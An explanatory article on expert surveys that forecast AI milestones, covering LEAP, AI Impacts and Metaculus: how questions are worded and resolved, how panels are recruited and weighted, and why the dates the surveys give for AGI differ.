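# Expert Forecasting Surveys on AI Milestones, and Why Low and High Forecasters Disagree

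## How experts are asked to forecast AI

In an expert forecasting survey, researchers ask a panel when AI will reach a stated milestone, or how likely it is to do so by a given year. Panels have included computer scientists, economists, policy specialists, staff of AI companies and people with a record of accurate forecasting in other fields. One such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has answered a new batch of questions roughly every month since June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate those predictions are, runs the panel.

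In LEAP's second wave of questions, in August and September 2025, the Institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones in mathematics and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one when the survey went out. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers 277 experts, the median forecast for 2040 was 60%. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and another quarter gave 81% or more.

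A milestone is an event like this one, specific enough that people can put a date on it. A forecast is the number a respondent gives for a milestone. The median is the middle forecast when all the forecasts are ordered from smallest to largest. The interquartile range runs from the forecast a quarter of the way through that order to the one three quarters of the way through (here 30% to 81%), so it covers the middle half of the panel. A median of 60% does not mean that 60% of experts expect AI to reach the milestone, or that many experts gave a number near 60.

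The Millennium Prize question has a yes-or-no outcome, so one probability per date is enough. For quantities, LEAP's respondents usually give quantile forecasts. In a quantile forecast, the respondent names a value that they think the outcome has a stated probability of falling below, typically 25%, 50% or 75%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the share of US work hours in which people will have help from generative AI in 2030. The median of the experts' 50% quantiles was 18% of hours. The medians of their 25% and 75% quantiles were 9% and 28%, which gives a rough idea of how unsure a typical expert is. The interquartile range of the 50% quantiles was 9% to 30%, which measures how much the experts disagree with one another. The two ranges are nearly the same on this question, but they could differ widely if experts gave similar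 50% quantiles while each was very unsure.

Respondents also write a rationale, their reasons for the number. Dan Mayland is a co-author of the LEAP report and a superforecaster, meaning someone whom organisers selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explained his Millennium Prize answers, which were 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The first number was so low because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. His 40% for 2030 was about double the median superforecaster's, so a reader who saw only the 2% could wrongly take him for a sceptic.

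On some questions, such as when a milestone will be reached, a higher number means slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert named 2050 as the year by which most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work), if that happens before 2100. Murphy and colleagues transform such answers before comparing groups, so that a larger value always means faster progress. This doesn't help when people give the same number for opposite reasons. When asked what share of scientific papers in 2030 would mention AI methods in their abstracts, some respondents gave low figures because they doubted that AI would be useful enough, and others because they expected it to become too ordinary to mention.

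The Millennium Prize forecasts are about a year old and predate two claimed solutions involving AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that one of the company's internal systems had produced a solution to the problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Quanta Magazine ran the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), with a note below it that the result was controversial. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with its model Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two groups behind the proof-checking software Lean certified both the formal statement and the proof within a day. But a few days later, Hindustan Times'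 *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the formal statement matches the real problem.

None of this automatically settles LEAP's question, because the rules call for a credible report by the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. The institute's president told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Still, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 10% or less for 2030, and those forecasts now look much harder to defend.

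### From Michie's poll to a monthly panel

Researchers have polled experts about the future of AI for about half a century. In 1973 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, published a poll of 67 computer scientists, which gave readers a range of professional opinion rather than one researcher's guess.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published a survey in 2014 that drew on conference participants and the most-cited authors in AI. Murphy and colleagues describe it as an attempt to measure the range of opinion, without questions whose answers could later be checked. The survey also provided early evidence that who responds can affect the results, because experts in theoretical AI were more likely than others to reply and to worry about AI's negative effects.

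Starting in 2016, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. It asked when they expected many specific milestones, as well as human-level AI in general. It repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with only slightly modified questions, so readers could compare answers across years, and its samples grew from a few hundred respondents to well over two thousand. For the 2022 round, it also matched some respondents to their own earlier replies. This helps show whether people changed their minds, since an average can also shift when different people answer. If respondents were paid, the payment did not depend on their accuracy.

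In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and subject experts gave forecasts, argued with one another and could then revise their numbers. Some of the questions concerned inputs to AI progress. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, compared their answers with the default settings of a model by the research group Epoch. Superforecasters' answers implied that spending on AI training would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and experts' answers implied 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch's default was 34% to 91.4%. Many of the tournament's questions had near-term dates, so the institute could check those answers, and it published an assessment of their accuracy in September 2025.

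LEAP combines most of these elements. It surveys the same people every month, and Murphy and colleagues call it the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. Each question has resolution criteria, rules fixed in advance for deciding the outcome, and the most accurate forecasters can win prizes. In the first three waves, respondents wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts. Most of those words came from members of the public, who answer the same questions as the experts. The Institute publishes summaries and extracts.

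In April and May 2026 the Institute repeated a question for the first time. The question, first asked in the summer of 2025, was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Turnover in the panel cannot explain these increases.

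Nobody can grade a forecast for 2040 until 2040. The Institute therefore includes questions with much earlier dates, some as early as the end of 2025, to see whether people who do well on those hold distinctive views about the long run. The plan is sensible, but it can't show in advance that short-run accuracy is a good guide to who is right about 2040.

### What a panel adds to a trend line or a chief executive's prediction

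Why ask people at all, when one could extend a graph? LEAP's question about driverless taxis gives a fairly clean answer. Autonomous vehicles provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland took yearly doubling as his starting point, and his published medians, 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, are almost exactly what doubling gives:

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2%, and 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3%.

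The panel's median expert forecast 20% for 2030, and its median superforecaster 8%. All of them could see the same history, but they disagreed about whether the trend would continue. That depends on factors the trend doesn't capture, such as how quickly firms can build the vehicles, how many cities will license them, and what regulators do after a bad accident. Mayland considered each of these and still forecast that the trend would continue. Without the written rationales, readers couldn't distinguish a forecaster who had weighed these obstacles from one who had only extended the trend.

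Forecasters sometimes have no reliable trend to extrapolate. One Millennium Prize Problem was solved in the 25 years after the Clay Institute drew up its list, but most of the problems are far older than the list, and one solution is a poor basis for a trend over either period. In other cases, there is a good trend, but experts expect it to break. Extrapolating past growth in a set of US white-collar occupations gave a 6.8% increase in jobs by 2030, whereas the median expert expected 2%.

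Statements by the heads of AI companies have a different weakness. It's often hard to say what would prove them wrong. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", but he gave no probability and no test. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried to compare his predictions with the panel's Millennium Prize forecast, it acknowledged that the implications of his predictions were somewhat unclear. Company leaders' money and reputations also depend on what the public believes about their products. A panel of several hundred people limits the influence of any one person's stake and shows the spread of opinion.

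Company leaders are still worth listening to because they know things that outsiders don't. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, perhaps within a year and a half, and the press later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Mayland called this the biggest single influence on his forecast. OpenAI, a rival laboratory, made its announcement about twenty months after the remark. If the result stands, Hassabis's remark was a better guide to the timing than the panel's median forecast of 20% by 2030.

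### What LEAP asks about

The Forecasting Research Institute wants forecasts that policymakers can use, so it recruits the kinds of experts they would be most inclined to consult and asks about much more than technical milestones. Each wave of the survey has five or six questions on a theme, which is sometimes a disputed mechanism. For the fourth wave, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the organisers chose questions to probe the idea that AI systems will speed up AI research and so set off an explosion of capabilities. Across the waves, the questions fall into five kinds.

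| Kind | What it covers | An example from the first three waves, with the experts' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Investment, electricity, talent | Share of US electricity that AI will use in 2030: median 7% |
| Capabilities | Performance on difficult tasks | Best AI score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems: median 75% |
| Adoption | How widely and how heavily people use AI | Share of US work hours with help from generative AI in 2030: median 18% |
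| Impacts | Effects on society, such as job losses or accidents | Growth in white-collar employment by 2030: median 2% |
| Scenarios | Bundles of outcomes that describe a whole trajectory | Share of the panel that will pick "rapid progress" as the best description of 2030: mean 23% |

A person may expect very capable systems but slow adoption, or heavy investment that produces little. A survey about capabilities alone would not capture these differences.

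The scenario question gives respondents three descriptions of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours. In the rapid scenario, no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and it can write a novel of Pulitzer Prize quality. No official statistic will show which description was right, so the Institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which one fits best.

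The 23% is therefore a prediction of the share of votes for "rapid" progress. The launch report originally presented it as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and readers objected. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers thank the Institute for revising both the report and the post. The distinction matters because an expert who felt certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to vote for "rapid".

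## Who sits on the panels

The experts on LEAP will settle the scenario question by voting in 2030, so the answer depends on who they are. Every median in the survey also depends on this, though less directly, because it describes only those who replied. Most of the people on the Institute's list never completed a survey.

### From invitation to completed survey

The Institute looks for experts in four fields: computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy. For computer science, Murphy and colleagues selected researchers who were highly cited or had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. They found economists through citations, conferences on the economics of AI and a standing panel of US economic experts. They drew industry names from contributors to leading AI models and staff of heavily funded AI companies, and policy names from the research staff of think tanks and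 similar bodies. They also invited everyone on TIME magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, and 12 of them joined.

The first list didn't produce enough respondents, so the team added more names.

| Field | Names on the first list | Names on the full list | People who completed a survey | Share of the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
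| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

People who work on AI policy were about three times as likely to take part as people in industry. This isn't very surprising, since many policy researchers' usual work is similar to giving opinions about the future of AI.

Invited experts could also recommend others, which added 172 invitees. To qualify, these people had to meet the requirements of one of the other sources or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers). Only seven of those who enrolled failed to meet these requirements. Referral takes little effort and can find qualified people whom a citation count would miss, but people may tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

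339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The total is higher than the 280 in the table, perhaps because the table leaves out people who came by referral. These counts also group people by field differently from the table, because the team reclassified people by their current job when they enrolled. For example, a computer scientist the team found through a well-cited paper, but who now works at an AI company, counts as industry.

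Many of the 339 panelists are prominent. Ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI, 54 of the 68 economists are professors, and 20 of the industry respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The other two groups were much easier to recruit. The Institute invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a company that keeps a list of them, and 60 took part. For the public sample, it first approached about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies, then sought out more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school. About 1,400 members of the public responded. They are probably more patient with long surveys than the average American, and weighting their answers by age, income or party doesn't correct for that.

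The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. In the second drop, policy experts lost the largest share of respondents (7.2%) and economists the smallest (1.7%). Losses like these are a good reason to compare only people who answered both times, as the Institute did with its repeated question in 2026.

The Institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much and members of the public receive $8 per survey, with additional prizes for accuracy and for the best rationales. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 minutes, and the median member of the public 29 minutes. The real times are probably longer for all three groups, because the clock stops when a respondent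 leaves the page, even to look something up. Superforecasters write more than 100 words in 47% of their rationales, compared with 25% for experts.

An expert who takes 44 minutes to complete a survey earns at most about $227 an hour. This is generous for a survey, but it may not tempt a senior engineer at a leading AI company, which could partly explain why so few people in industry replied.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

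If some kinds of people are more likely to reply than others, the raw results lean towards their views. Murphy and colleagues correct for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. The analyst weights respondents so that one trait, such as age, has the same distribution among them as on the original list. The analyst then does the same for a second trait, which makes the match on the first slightly worse, and repeats the process until all the traits are close to their targets. The traits used for LEAP are age, years of experience, gender, continent, education, employment at a leading AI laboratory and ties to Effective Altruism. Each of the four fields also gets a quarter of the total weight. The targets come only from the original list, but people who joined through later additions or referrals still receive weights.

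Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they will do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophes caused by AI. Among respondents, 28% had ties to the movement, compared with 14% of invitees. The definition of ties is deliberately broad and includes anyone who works on AI safety and anyone whose employer has ever had funding ties to the movement, even if they would not call themselves effective altruists.

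Suppose, purely for illustration, that respondents with these ties forecast 40% on some question and everyone else forecasts 20%. The unweighted mean is

0.28 × 40% + 0.72 × 20% = 25.6%.

To restore the invited shares, each respondent with ties gets a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and each of the others gets 86/72, or about 1.19. The mean becomes

0.14 × 40% + 0.86 × 20% = 22.8%.

The median in this example is 20% before and after weighting, because 20% is the majority answer in both cases. LEAP reports medians for most of its questions, which is one reason to expect weighting to have little effect on those results.

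It had little effect. Murphy and colleagues measured each shift in standard deviations, which reflect how widely the forecasts on a question are spread. In all three waves, the typical change in the experts' median was zero. The largest was a fall of 0.38 standard deviations on one forecast in the second wave, a noticeable but unusual change. The team found no meaningful change in the overall results when it reduced the weight of people with ties to Effective Altruism.

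This is good evidence that the recorded traits aren't distorting the medians much. But raking can't adjust for a trait nobody recorded. Suppose that, among economists of the same age, education and experience, those who find AI exciting are more likely to accept the invitation. An analyst couldn't use the data to distinguish them from the economists who declined.

In the invented example, respondents without ties to Effective Altruism forecast 20%. If the people without such ties who ignored the invitation would have forecast 10%, the mean for everyone on the list would be about 15%, but the weighted figure would still be 22.8%. Because roughly 93% of the list is missing, this kind of error could be large, and stable medians under reweighting would not reveal it.

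Staff of the leading AI laboratories are the most obviously underrepresented group. Murphy and colleagues define these as the ten laboratories behind the 20 models that took the most computing power to train. They employed 18% of the invitees but only 8% of the respondents. Weighting raises the share to 16%, so each of these respondents counts about double, and perhaps two dozen people represent all the invitees from these laboratories. The people closest to an unreleased model may well be the busiest and the least free to discuss what they know. But forecasts rarely differ much among LEAP's four fields, so a few more replies from industry are less likely to change the medians much.

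Interviews can include some of the people surveys miss, but they have a worse selection problem. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released videos of 12 current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety-team members are over-represented. Nobody can reweight a sample like that, because there is no list of invitees to compare it with.

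### Everyone who published at a conference

The surveys described in AI Impacts' *FAQ* use a simpler rule. The organisers write to every author they can reach who has published at certain leading venues, without judging who is an expert. Until 2022 these venues were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

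AI Impacts sent out the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, down from 15% a year earlier. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

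The exclusions amount to 23% of the replies. In its FAQ, AI Impacts criticises a rival survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, for apparently excluding about 20% of completed responses. Removing people who should not have been invited is reasonable, but the size of the cut suggests that even a simple rule is hard to apply to 20,000 email addresses.

These response rates are fairly normal. AI Impacts points out that the rival survey's rate was only 4%. It also cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. It matters more whether the people who reply think differently from those who don't, because that can bias the sample even when the response rate is normal.

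The organisers try to prevent self-selection by offering $50, sending many reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about AI have no special reason to take part. For the 2023 round they also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Katja Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that most groups responded at similar rates, but women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at 84%. The second group expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents did, so a balanced sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

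The most persuasive check concerns the survey's best-known result, a median probability of 5% that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. But AI Impacts found the same 5% median among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it, so the critics' explanation is hard to sustain. However, these respondents, who are the least likely to bias the sample, have also thought least about the question.

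A commenter in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each $100 to respond. The 2023 round paid respondents about $138,000 in total, so this design would cost less only if fewer than about 1,380 people replied, a response rate of just under 35%. A 30% response rate would be double the 2023 rate and still yield 1,200 respondents. The higher rate seems worth the smaller sample, because nonresponse is the survey's main weakness.

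AI Impacts is also short of people from the leading companies. According to Portfolio, the organisers think this is because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey finds its names. LEAP invites such people, but most don't take part. Weighting can partly correct for this because the Institute knows what share of its invitation list they made up. AI Impacts has no comparable figure for researchers who never appeared on its list.

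### Does building AI help people forecast it?

There is some evidence that AI researchers are bad at predicting AI, and if they are, even a perfect sample of them would be a poor guide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests in which people forecast AI's scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In 2021 the forecasters expected much slower progress than occurred. They underestimated progress again in a follow-up for 2023, and experts underestimated it by even more.

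Researchers' answers can also be hard to reconcile with one another. In the December 2024 survey, as Portfolio reports, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance of automating all occupations by 2098. The definitions differ, but the organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap, and people with a settled view of the future would probably not give answers so far apart.

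Expertise in AI might not carry over to forecasting. A researcher who knows how to train a model has no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals will adopt it or what regulators will allow, and many of LEAP's questions depend on such things. Few researchers get regular feedback on their forecasts, either.

The case for asking AI researchers anyway is that they are well placed to judge which technical obstacles are serious and which ones colleagues have already overcome. Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues more modestly that governments have to act on some guess about AI, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She also says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. The surveys are still useful for finding out what researchers believe, which helps in checking claims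 such as that nobody who works in AI is worried about it.

Grace's argument justifies consulting researchers, but not consulting only them. LEAP's superforecasters offer a useful comparison because they were chosen for their forecasting record rather than their subject knowledge. They aren't always more cautious than the experts. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028.

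## How a milestone becomes a question that can be scored

The question about eight-hour software tasks specifies a success rate, a kind of task and a length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures these things, so its results can show who was right. "When will AI be as good as a human programmer?" is harder to score, because two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it had happened. Survey designers therefore replace the broad question with a narrower one. The forecasts then apply only to the narrower one, which people who quote them often forget.

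### Three ways to answer

For an event such as solving a Millennium Prize Problem, LEAP's respondents give a probability for each date. When a question has several possible outcomes, respondents divide 100% among them, as they did when the Institute asked whether AI would be a technology of the decade, the century or the millennium. Murphy and colleagues summarise these answers with the mean, because the medians might not add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide their 100% among three outcomes as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. The median for each outcome is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%.

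When the answer is a quantity, respondents usually give three quantiles. One question asks for the highest score any AI model will have achieved on FrontierMath by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The three numbers for each date must be in ascending order, and the team removes any answer that breaks this rule. The team also raised every FrontierMath forecast below 19% to 19%, because a model had already scored that much and a record can't go down. Such corrections affected less than 1% of forecasts.

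For a few questions, respondents give a single estimate and have no way to show how sure they are of it. In the second wave, the Institute asked what percentage of LEAP's experts would agree, by the end of 2030, that shallow reasoning is a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. It asked the same about poor long-term memory and several other weaknesses.

### What the rules have to settle

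Resolution criteria have to establish what counts, by what date, who decides, and what happens if the expected data never appear. The FrontierMath question, for example, covers only the three tiers of difficulty the benchmark had when the Institute wrote the question, not the harder fourth tier that Epoch, which runs the benchmark, was adding. Epoch's published score normally settles the question, but if Epoch changes the problems in any way other than adding that tier, the Institute will commission a test on the April 2025 version. If nobody reports a score in the final year, perhaps because models already solve over 90% of the problems and the test has become uninteresting, the Institute will decide with help from at least three outside specialists. It can also adjust or disqualify a score if the model had seen the problems in training.

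The Millennium Prize rules leave more to judgement. They require a credible report from the Clay Institute and substantial help from AI. Five mathematicians who specialise in the field would vote on whether the AI-assisted part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". If the Clay Institute accepts Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, these five would have to judge whether he could have found it without Claude, which proof-checking software cannot determine.

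The rules also don't say whether a credible report has to mean that the prize was awarded. Mayland assumed the two-year wait would apply, and so gave only 2% for 2027. Someone with the same opinion of AI's mathematical ability could reasonably have given a much higher number if they thought an earlier statement from the Clay Institute would be enough.

Respondents also see background figures, which can influence their answers and are sometimes wrong. For the question about work hours, they saw that generative AI already assisted with about 2% of US work hours. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the figure respondents saw, but only about four times the revised one. For driverless taxis, the Institute calculated its 0.27% figure for the end of 2024 by dividing the number of trips Waymo reported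 in April 2025 by an estimate of all US trips in 2024. If Waymo grew between the end of 2024 and April 2025, the true starting point was lower, and a forecast that doubles the 0.27% every year, like Mayland's, starts too high.

Careful drafting doesn't always prevent misunderstandings. The third wave included a question about how much classroom time American pupils would spend with AI tutoring tools. The team had vetted it extensively, but respondents interpreted it in opposite ways, so Murphy and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

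The Institute prefers to settle questions with published data. Where none exist, it plans to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. It won't settle the question about AI as a technology of the decade or century, because it considers the answer too subjective. Instead, it offered $200 prizes for the most thoughtful rationales.

### How wording moves dates

Two clear questions about the same event can still produce different dates. AI Impacts tests for this by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. Some respondents see a fixed probability, such as 50%, and name the number of years until AI has that chance of reaching a milestone. Others see a fixed number of years, such as 20, and give the probability that AI will reach the milestone within that time. Someone who answers "20 years" to the first version should answer "50%" to the second, but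 people who see fixed years have tended to give answers that imply later dates. AI Impacts therefore uses both versions and combines the results.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much larger effect. AI Impacts asks some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labour", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. In the 2023 survey, the date for an even chance was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 56 years in the following round.

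If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same. Connacher Murphy, the first author of the LEAP report, wrote in a forum discussion that people can reasonably dispute this equivalence. Perhaps an occupation also includes responsibility for the result, or deciding which task comes next. The lead-up to the questions also differs. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents consider particular jobs, including one they expect to be among the last to be automated, which may make them think of the hardest cases. The claim that "AI researchers expect machines to match humans by 2042" is therefore true for only one of the two wordings.

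The format in which people write a very small probability can change their answer. In 2023 research by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Murphy regards this as a problem with measuring tiny probabilities, rather than a typical effect of survey wording, and that seems right. Most of LEAP's forecasts are nowhere near zero, so wording can't change them by such a large factor, although it could still shift them by a decade or two.

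### Why 2050, 2042 and 2032 don't answer the same question

In its April and May 2026 wave, LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked when this would happen, if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AGI to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. AGI must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

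The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100. If it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but the condition makes a difference. Take a respondent whose answers match the expert medians. Their overall probability that the panel will agree by 2050 is

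0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% quantiles, which suggests a date of roughly 2057.

AI Impacts' date of 2042 and the dates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, look much more optimistic. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

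| Question | Who answered | What has to happen | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, AGI | Experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system meets the definition above | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Machine-learning authors, from December 2024 | Machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
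| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Users of the site, July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests, including a conversation test, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Users of the site, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a long conversation with judges and the assembly of a model car | October 2032 |

The definitions alone don't explain why LEAP's date is later than AI Impacts'. LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person, whereas AI Impacts requires machines to be better and cheaper at everything. A machine that met that requirement would very probably meet LEAP's technical standard too. If the same people answered both questions, one would expect them to give LEAP's version the earlier date, unless they thought the panel or the market would be slow to catch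 up.

But AI Impacts asks researchers who publish in machine learning, while most of LEAP's experts work in other fields or in industry. The two surveys also calculate their middle dates differently. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50%. LEAP takes the median of the years that individuals name. AI Impacts also tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, while a LEAP respondent who fears a catastrophe could reflect that by giving less than 80%.

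Metaculus's questions are about specific tests. A system could pass every test on the 2032 list and still be unable to do nine tenths of a lawyer's work, so an earlier date makes sense. But the list also includes a physical task, which LEAP leaves out. Metaculus users may also expect faster progress than LEAP's experts do. The published dates don't show how much each explanation matters, and finding out would require asking both groups the same question.

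Forecasters answering LEAP's question must also predict when a panel will believe that AGI has arrived. People may recognise AGI years after it arrives, or disagree about it for decades. The Institute has planned monthly survey waves only through 2028, so a vote in 2050 would need a different panel.

### Forecasting a vote

Three questions in LEAP's first three waves ask forecasters to predict what share of the panel will hold a particular opinion at the end of 2030. One is about cognitive limitations, another is about the barriers that have slowed AI adoption, and the third is about the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Settling questions by a panel vote lets the Institute reward accuracy on subjects that have no official data, such as whether an AI system's reasoning is shallow.

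The answers are harder to interpret than they look. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 30% chance that memory will still be a major problem in 2030. In that case, they expect 80% of the panel to call it a serious limitation. They give the other 70% to a future where engineers have mostly solved the problem and only 20% of the panel still calls it serious. The share that they expect on average is

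0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%.

The median of their forecast is 20%, because that is the result in the more likely future. LEAP scores single estimates by squared error, so the best answer to enter is the average, 38%. If the rule used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, which is also what someone who simply reports the most likely result would enter. Both numbers differ from the 30% probability that memory will still be a major problem.

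Another respondent might be certain that the panel will remain divided, with 38% calling memory a serious limitation. This person also enters 38%, although they expect a lasting disagreement and the first respondent expects a clear majority one way or the other. To recover the first respondent's probability from the 38%, a reader would need to know both of the shares they had in mind:

probability = (answer − lower share) ÷ (higher share − lower share) = (38 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 30%.

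LEAP doesn't ask for these shares. The answer equals the probability only when the respondent expects the panel to vote unanimously in each future, with opposite results in the two.

### Slow, moderate and rapid

This matters most for the scenario question, which readers often treat as LEAP's overall verdict on AI. The question is more than three pages long, and most of that text describes what AI can do at the end of 2030 in each scenario.

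| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid advances, but improvements rather than revolutions | Years of work take days, weeks or months |
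| Fiction | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that publishers would release after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Cars | No car can drive itself everywhere that a person can | Such cars exist | They are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can also go off-road |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Work in any home in the world and also fix the plumbing |

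An ability counts if some system has it, even if hardly anyone uses it. The system has to be about as reliable as a professional, and running it can't cost more than the professional's pay for the same amount of time. Respondents then forecast what share of the panel will choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) as the best match. The experts' mean forecast was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

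Respondents had to predict the votes of a panel that the instructions described as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists. Among the people who answered the first three waves, about 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. The mismatch probably makes little difference, since LEAP experts from different fields give similar forecasts, but the description should be accurate because respondents are predicting how that panel will vote.

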